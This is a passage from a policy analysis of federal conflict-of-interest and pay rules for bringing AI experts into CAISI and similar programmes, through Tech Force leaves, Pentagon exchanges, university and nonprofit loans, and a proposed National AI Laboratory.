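The assumption about policymaking may not hold everywhere either. *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) reports that War Force, the Pentagon's branch of the programme, promises its young recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact". That access is harmless for a graduate with no company stock, but it would not be for a manager on leave from an AI supplier who led a team of such recruits.

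The most important assumption, which OPM asked the office to make, is that every participant will stay out of any matter affecting her company. The office replied that such recusal would largely eliminate her power to help her employer. At CAISI it would also keep her from doing much of her job, since an evaluator who keeps her shares may already lose two to four days' work a week.

Leave makes the restriction harder to avoid. An Alphabet engineer on leave could not test Google's models even if she had sold all her shares, because her employer's interests still count as her own. She would also know that the people whose product she was judging might soon decide whether to promote her.

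A lab manager on leave could be much more useful at an agency such as the Internal Revenue Service, which lost at least 2,000 technology staff in 2025 and wants to modernise its systems. She would still have to stay out of decisions on whether to buy her company's AI models, and probably those of its close competitors.

Tech Force could still help CAISI through its public track, because those recruits have no employer to return to. LawAI's *US Tech Force* suggests adding the testing and monitoring of AI models to the programme's work, partly because such work would attract good candidates. But agencies must pay Tech Force recruits from their own budgets, so the programme would not relieve CAISI's shortage of money.

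### OPM's case and its critics

Kupor (2026) argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* that nearly everyone the government might want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay. He wrote that making recruits give it up would be "unworkable" and that restructuring it would be complex. He called section 209 "an existential challenge" for the programme. The opinion binds the whole executive branch, so OPM can use the same reasoning for other exchanges, and Kupor promised more of them.

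This is a recruiter's judgement, and OPM has not published a count of people who refused to join because they would lose stock. Kupor had sounded much less worried in December. He told reporters then that OPM had examined the conflict issues and did not expect them to keep people away. LawAI did share the concern, particularly about senior managers, who have the most pay at stake.

By March, OPM had promised that managers could keep their stock, and the Justice Department had said that older grants could keep vesting. Three months later, only one manager had started, so protecting equity was not enough to get managers into office. The delay is weak evidence of how many managers equity had deterred, however, because Tech Force was also slow to place its early-career recruits, and a pipeline of fifteen people suggests that some managers were willing to serve.

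Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, thinks the government's opinion addresses the wrong statute. It covers section 209, but he told Nextgov/FCW that the danger lies in section 208. He doubted that someone who owned AI stock could advise on AI without conflicts. "In the Bush administration, this would have been a no-go," he said, adding that he would not have an ethics lawyer "babysit" an appointee.

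Painter's objection is strong where the adviser's employer sells AI to the government, but weaker for someone like an Uber manager who rebuilds a benefits website. Tech Force covers both kinds of work, so a single rule for the whole programme would be either too strict for the Uber manager or too loose for the AI adviser. The Commerce Department's review of each nominee's duties is sensible, but it creates the supervision that Painter wanted to avoid.

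Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, objects to the programme itself. Its senior ethics counsel, Cynthia Brown, asked why the government was replacing its former technologists with people who "may still be beholden to an outside employer". She wants recruits to leave their companies before joining the government. That would end the divided loyalty, but recruits would again lose their unvested stock, which OPM considered unworkable.

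### The complaint about Kupor

In August 2026 CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor had broken the conflict rules himself. Its *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest* (2026) concerns his shares in Robinhood, a financial services company he had named as a Tech Force partner in a December 2025 interview. In June 2026 he sold between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of Robinhood stock.

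The ethics agreement Kupor signed in April 2025, before his Senate confirmation, did not require him to sell his Robinhood shares. According to *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He’s Also an Investor* (2026), an OPM spokesperson told the news site NOTUS that the Office of Government Ethics had not suggested a sale because OPM had no financial relationship with the company. CREW replied that he still had to stay out of matters affecting any company whose shares he kept. It asked what part he had played in choosing the partners and whether anyone had reviewed his holdings again once Tech Force began.

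Partners supply training and staff, and in return they get publicity and a chance to recruit. The complaint is an allegation, and a violation of section 208 may be difficult to prove. An investigator would have to show that Kupor took part in a particular matter and knew it would have a direct and predictable effect on Robinhood's finances.

An ethics review at the start of a job can miss potential conflicts that arise later. Ethics officials examined Kupor's holdings eight months before OPM launched Tech Force with Robinhood as a partner. A manager on leave could have the same problem if her agency moved her to a new project or began negotiating with her employer. LawAI notes that ethics offices may need to look at such conflicts case by case as they arise. A programme with a hundred managers would need enough ethics staff to do that throughout their terms.

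CREW also asked how Tech Force would enforce the limits on work after government, since its managers expect to return to their companies. A manager who recuses herself from every decision affecting her company can still learn how an agency plans its spending and whom to call there, and her company could benefit from that knowledge.

### How the Pentagon borrows company staff

The Defense Department has an older scheme, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, that protects participants' income more fully. Congress created it through the defence act for 2017, and the department put it into effect in July 2018, according to *Public Private Talent Exchange Program*, a page from the department's civilian personnel service (DCPAS). Under the statute, in *Title 10 Armed Forces*, the company continues to pay the employee, who generally gets no pay from the department but still counts as a Defense Department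 employee under sections 208 and 209.

Congress approved the company's payments in this case, so they do not depend on the six factors. The employee keeps her normal salary and her stock. But she also has to stay out of matters affecting her company, so a lab's employee could not test the lab's models under this scheme.

These exchanges have not been easy to fill. *Trading Places* (2021), a study by the nonpartisan Partnership for Public Service, examined programmes at several agencies, where some managers said that finding companies and company staff was their hardest recruitment task. Companies might worry about losing federal contracts, and the ethics review, financial disclosure and security clearance could put off both firms and employees. Since participants typically keep their company pay, the difficulty of recruiting them supports the view that lost income is only one of several obstacles.

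The Office of Government Ethics warned that hosting company staff brings a "heightened risk of financial conflicts of interest" and "divided loyalties". Programme managers told the Partnership for Public Service that they had avoided conflicts through careful design, though they were judging their own work. The model fits cases like one in the Partnership's study, in which Customs and Border Protection borrowed a Walt Disney executive to improve airport queues. He knew a great deal about managing crowds, and Disney presumably had little to gain from how the agency arranged its signs.

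Leave works less well when the government body hosting the employee is a major customer of the employer. Chief technology officers from Palantir and Meta have joined the Army Reserve's Detachment 201, a unit for technology executives. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that more executives followed in 2026 and that ethics watchdogs raised concerns about conflicts of interest.

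### Digital services that managed without company leave

Earlier programmes brought technologists into government for fixed terms without arranging for companies to hold their jobs open. The US Digital Service began under President Obama. The US Digital Corps, an early-career fellowship, followed in 2022 and had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. President Biden's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI.

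These figures show that the government can recruit hundreds of technologists without leaves of absence from their employers, but they don't establish that it can recruit senior lab staff this way, because nobody has published how much equity the recruits gave up. Digital Corps fellows, at least, were mostly too early in their careers to have much equity.

Political decisions did more visible damage to these programmes than pay or ethics rules. In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a technology consultancy inside the government, and turned the Digital Service into the home of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. A hiring freeze stopped the Digital Corps from announcing a new cohort that year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). The Corps survived, and Robles (2026), in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class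 of fellows yet*, reported a record graduating class in July 2026, probably fellows who started in 2024.

A researcher who resigns from her lab is more useful to CAISI than one on leave. Once she has sold her shares, she can help write standards for the whole industry and, usually after a year, test her old lab's models. A researcher on leave can do neither while she remains the lab's employee.

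## Can experts be lent by universities and nonprofits?

A university or nonprofit can lend an expert to a federal agency for up to four years while she keeps her job and salary. Her salary can exceed the federal pay ceiling, and the loan may cost the agency nothing. But a loan does little for experts who own equity in AI labs, because they face much the same conflict-of-interest rules as other officials.

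### Who may lend, and on what terms

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets agencies borrow staff from state, local and tribal governments, universities and certain other organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) limits the last group to associations of governments or officials, federally funded research centres, and nonprofits that advise, educate or do research for governments or universities as a principal function. For-profit companies do not qualify, so an AI lab cannot lend staff this way. A lab's charitable foundation would not qualify just by being a nonprofit.

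Before an agency can borrow a nonprofit's employee, it must certify the nonprofit. The nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, its bylaws, proof of its nonprofit status and evidence of what it does. According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the certification is permanent, and other agencies can accept it.

The expert must have worked for the university or nonprofit for at least 90 days in a career position. An AI lab researcher could therefore resign, join a university and go to CAISI on loan three months later. But the Office of Personnel Management tells agencies not to arrange loans to suit an employee's personal interests, and the researcher would still own her vested shares in the lab.

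A loan lasts up to two years and can be extended by two more. The parties negotiate who pays, so the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. Either side can end the loan at any time, and the agreement should guarantee the expert her old job or a comparable one. That guarantee helps protect her against political risk. If Collin Burns had come to CAISI on loan from a university, he could have gone back there when the administration changed its mind, but he would not have recovered any shares he had given up.

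The loan can be either a detail, in which the expert remains the lender's employee, or an appointment, in which she becomes a temporary federal employee.

| | Detail | Appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Usually her existing salary, even if it exceeds the federal ceiling | Federal pay for the post |
| Section 208 | Applies | Applies |
| Certificate of divestiture | No | Yes |
| May appraise or discipline federal staff | No | No |

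Agencies almost always use details, according to *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Government Ethics to ethics officials. In 2001 the House passed a bill that would have made people on detail eligible for certificates of divestiture, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law.

### A professor with lab shares

Suppose a computer science professor earns $250,000 a year and owns $2 million of shares in a private AI lab, which she received for consulting. Her university lends her to CAISI on a two-year detail. Five criminal conflict laws apply to her:

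| Section | What it restricts | What it means for the professor |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | Taking pay for representing others before the government | She cannot share in fees for such work, even if a colleague does it |
| 205 | Representing others before the government, paid or not | She can draft her team's federal grant application, but a colleague must sign and submit it |
| 207 | Representing others after leaving office | She can never represent her university or a lab before the government on a specific case she worked on at CAISI |
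| 208 | Working on matters that affect her finances or her employer's | She must stay out of matters affecting her lab shares, and out of many affecting her university |
| 209 | Outside pay for government work | Her university may keep paying her, but the lab may not pay her for serving |

Section 209 bans outside pay for government work, but it exempts money from state treasuries, so state universities can keep paying the experts they lend. For other lenders, Cusick relied on informal Justice Department advice that the ban cannot apply because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act expressly allows them to pay.

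The loan therefore solves her pay problem. The top salary in CAISI's recent job notices is $197,200, so she would lose at least $105,600 over two years in an ordinary job there.

Owning shares would limit the work of an academic on loan to CAISI as much as it would any other evaluator's. Her university's interests could limit her work further if she keeps working there part-time during the loan, because the exemption for academics on leave would not apply.

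Cusick wrote that borrowed experts with conflicting investments normally seek a waiver or recuse themselves, and that selling is "an unusual choice". A waiver is unlikely for an expert whose $2 million of shares make up most of her wealth. CAISI could order her to sell them, because the general ethics standards also apply to people on detail, and she would have no certificate to postpone the tax.

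If she holds ordinary shares, going without the certificate costs her little. In the earlier tax example, the certificate was worth about $29,000 over two years, much less than the $105,600 in salary she keeps by choosing a detail over an appointment. But if her shares came from the kind of stock option that loses its tax advantage in an early sale, she would do better to take an appointment, accept federal pay and get the certificate, because losing that advantage cost $211,200 in the earlier example.

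### What happened at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, has used these loans far more than other science agencies. It had 176 borrowed scientists, known as rotators, in fiscal year 2015, according to *NSF Reviewing Use of Rotating Scientists, May Seek New Hiring Authorities* (Ambrose, 2016). NIST and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had 24 combined.

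Rotators held 29 of the 88 executive positions in NSF's science directorates in November 2017, including 5 of 11 in computer science, according to the Government Accountability Office's *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results* (2018). Only four of the 88 positions were vacant. NSF generally opened its vacancies to both rotators and federal applicants, so these figures don't show how many positions would have stayed empty without rotators.

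The freedom to exceed federal pay seems to have helped most in technical fields. In 2017, 63 of NSF's 162 rotators earned more than $187,000, the maximum for senior federal executives. Those 63 averaged about $224,000, and 36 of them worked in the computing and engineering directorates. NSF decided against capping rotators' salaries because managers on an internal task force thought a cap would seriously threaten recruitment, though this was their judgement rather than a count of people who refused.

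NSF's inspector general estimated that using rotators instead of permanent staff cost an extra $6.7 million in fiscal year 2012. From 2017, NSF required universities to pay 10% of the salary and benefits of newly recruited rotators unless it granted a waiver. Universities paid at least that much for 54 of the first 55 rotators affected, so the charge did not stop those universities from lending staff. However, the count would not include any university that refused to lend at all.

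*Rotator Study* (Freyman 2022), an internal NSF evaluation, found that by fiscal year 2019 rotators cost less than comparable federal staff. But it compared only salaries and benefits. NSF also spent about $4.2 million on rotators' living allowances and research travel in 2017, so a full comparison might still have shown that rotators cost more.

Conflicts of interest were a persistent worry because rotators help decide which universities get grants and most return to a university afterwards. For the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017), auditors asked three rotators to open files on grants that they or their universities had received. A warning appeared each time, but all three could click past it. One rotator ran the division that had funded her own project and could read the confidential reviews of her proposal.

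The auditors also found that three rotators had applied for new NSF grants while working at the agency, which the rules forbid. NSF funded two of the proposals, for $329,667 and $783,506. Its lawyers considered two of the three applications to be continuations of earlier work, which the rules allow. The audit found weak controls but no proof that anyone had steered money to themselves. The three rotators in the test were visibly uncomfortable about opening the files.

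CAISI would need stronger controls than a warning screen to keep evaluators who own shares in AI labs from seeing the results of tests from which they were recused.

NSF also let rotators manage federal staff, which OPM's guidance has explicitly ruled out since 2022. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that in October 2024 rotators still held 27 of the agency's 279 supervisory posts, including half of its division director positions. Zhang (2026) reported in *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates* that NSF has since put career staff in charge. OPM's limit would also apply at CAISI, where a borrowed expert could lead a testing project but not appraise, reward or discipline the federal employees on it.

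Loans don't protect a programme from political decisions either. In 2025, the National Science Foundation planned to cut its temporary staff, including rotators, from 368 to about 70, according to its staff memo *Workforce Restructuring Actions*. Artificial intelligence was among the priorities for the remaining posts.

After decades of loans, there is little evidence on whether borrowed scientists do better work than permanent staff. By 2018, NSF had not fully evaluated the borrowed scientists' results, partly because they worked in the same teams as permanent staff. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office found that OPM did not know how often agencies used the loan programme.

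### Borrowed experts at the AI Safety Institute

CAISI used at least one of these loans in its early days as the US AI Safety Institute. Adam Russell, who directed the AI division at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, joined as chief vision officer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, according to the Information Sciences Institute's *Adam Russell*.

Stanford University lent Rob Reich, a professor of political science and social ethics, to the institute as a senior adviser. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, Reich joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything", and described the institute's early budget as "couch change". A Stanford public service programme helped pay for his leave, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich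 to Serve as Senior Advisor*. Neither account names the legal authority for the loan.

These cases show that universities will lend people to an AI institute that has almost no money. They show little about lab equity, since neither man is publicly known to have held any, and neither man's job centred on testing models.

CAISI still welcomes outside help. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* listed federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and nonprofit collaborations as ways to get involved. It did not mention loans under the Act, but the list was not exhaustive. A loan paid for by the lender could be especially useful while CAISI has little money and no advertised vacancies on its teams.

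### Who pays the lender?

When a nonprofit lends the government an expert for free, a philanthropic donor often pays her salary. Critics worry that wealthy donors with investments in AI can use these arrangements to influence policy.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made this complaint about the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, held senior White House roles in 2021 and 2022. The newspaper reported that he used the Act to bring in Benjamin Buchanan from the same centre to work on AI policy. It also reported that both men had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, that the staff Matheny hired pushed for policies Anthropic supported, and that some people considered the arrangement a conflict of interest.

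Section 208 probably does not cover this kind of connection. It counts the lender's finances as the expert's own, but not those of the lender's donors. A rule might raise the value of an AI company and make the donor richer, and the donor might then give more to the nonprofit, but that chain is probably too uncertain to count as a direct and predictable effect. Yet a professor with $1,000 of private shares in the company could not work on the same rule without a waiver.

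The critics' concern about selection is reasonable, because donors can decide which experts can afford to serve. A borrowed expert may also hope to return to an organisation that depends on the same donor. But agreeing with Anthropic on a policy is weak evidence of improper influence, because people who worry about AI risks might support that policy no matter who paid them. A borrowed expert who owns no shares also gains nothing directly when Anthropic's value rises.

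The Office of Personnel Management requires each loan agreement to explain how the agency and the lender will share the costs, but its list of required contents does not include the lender's donors. Before accepting a loan, an agency could at least ask the lender to name its major donors and their AI investments, and then publish the answers.

The Federation of American Scientists discusses a related idea: a nonprofit foundation that would raise private money and run fellowships to support NIST. If the foundation chose the fellows itself and pooled its donations, no single donor could pick who served. The foundation would still need a policy on gifts from AI companies and their investors.

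### A national AI laboratory

The federation's main proposal would place experts outside the civil service. The Commerce Department would sponsor a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government over the long term under outside management. The best-known such centre is probably NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs.

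Such a laboratory could hire without following civil service procedures and pay more than the federal ceiling. The Federation of American Scientists puts the total pay of senior AI researchers in industry at no less than five times that ceiling, or about $986,000 at CAISI's current top rate. The laboratory's budget would still limit what it could pay. Twenty researchers at that rate would cost almost $20 million a year, a large part of the "few tens of millions" proposed for a small version. The full version would resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year, or roughly $186,000 per person for everything, including computers and buildings.

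The federation therefore also relies on other attractions, especially the freedom to do and publish important research. That freedom could matter to researchers who saw the administration stop CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026, though a laboratory that depends on the same department for money might face similar pressure.

Like other contractors' staff, the laboratory's researchers would probably fall outside section 208. Federal contracting rules require the laboratory to be free of organisational conflicts of interest, to act in the public interest and to disclose its affairs to its sponsor, so a frontier AI company could hardly run it. But the proposal does not cover an individual evaluator who owns, say, $2 million of shares in a company whose model she is testing. Commerce would have to settle that in its agreement with the operator. Requiring her to sell would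 impose the same loss she would face at CAISI, while letting her keep the shares would give AI companies and the public reason to doubt her results.

The proposal would also take time, since recent centres needed about 18 months from the first announcement. For example, the government announced its plan for NIST's cybersecurity centre in April 2013 and chose an operator in September 2014. On that timetable, an AI laboratory announced by Commerce in December 2026 would open around June 2028. Commerce would first have to show that no existing centre could do the work, publish at least three notices over 90 days and secure steady funding.

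The laboratory could test a model and advise Commerce on whether the model's capabilities justified export controls. But like any contractor, it could not issue export rules or restrict the model. Commerce would also need its own experts to judge the laboratory's work. The Federation of American Scientists expects CAISI to provide them, so CAISI's recruitment problem would remain.

Borrowing the laboratory's researchers would strengthen CAISI, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federally funded centres to lend staff. But a researcher on loan would immediately come under section 208, and any shares she had kept in an AI lab would again limit what she could work on. She would also have to avoid decisions that sent money to her own laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security faced this conflict when it borrowed national laboratory staff to help set its research priorities. Cusick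 cites a 2005 congressional audit that told the department to improve its safeguards.
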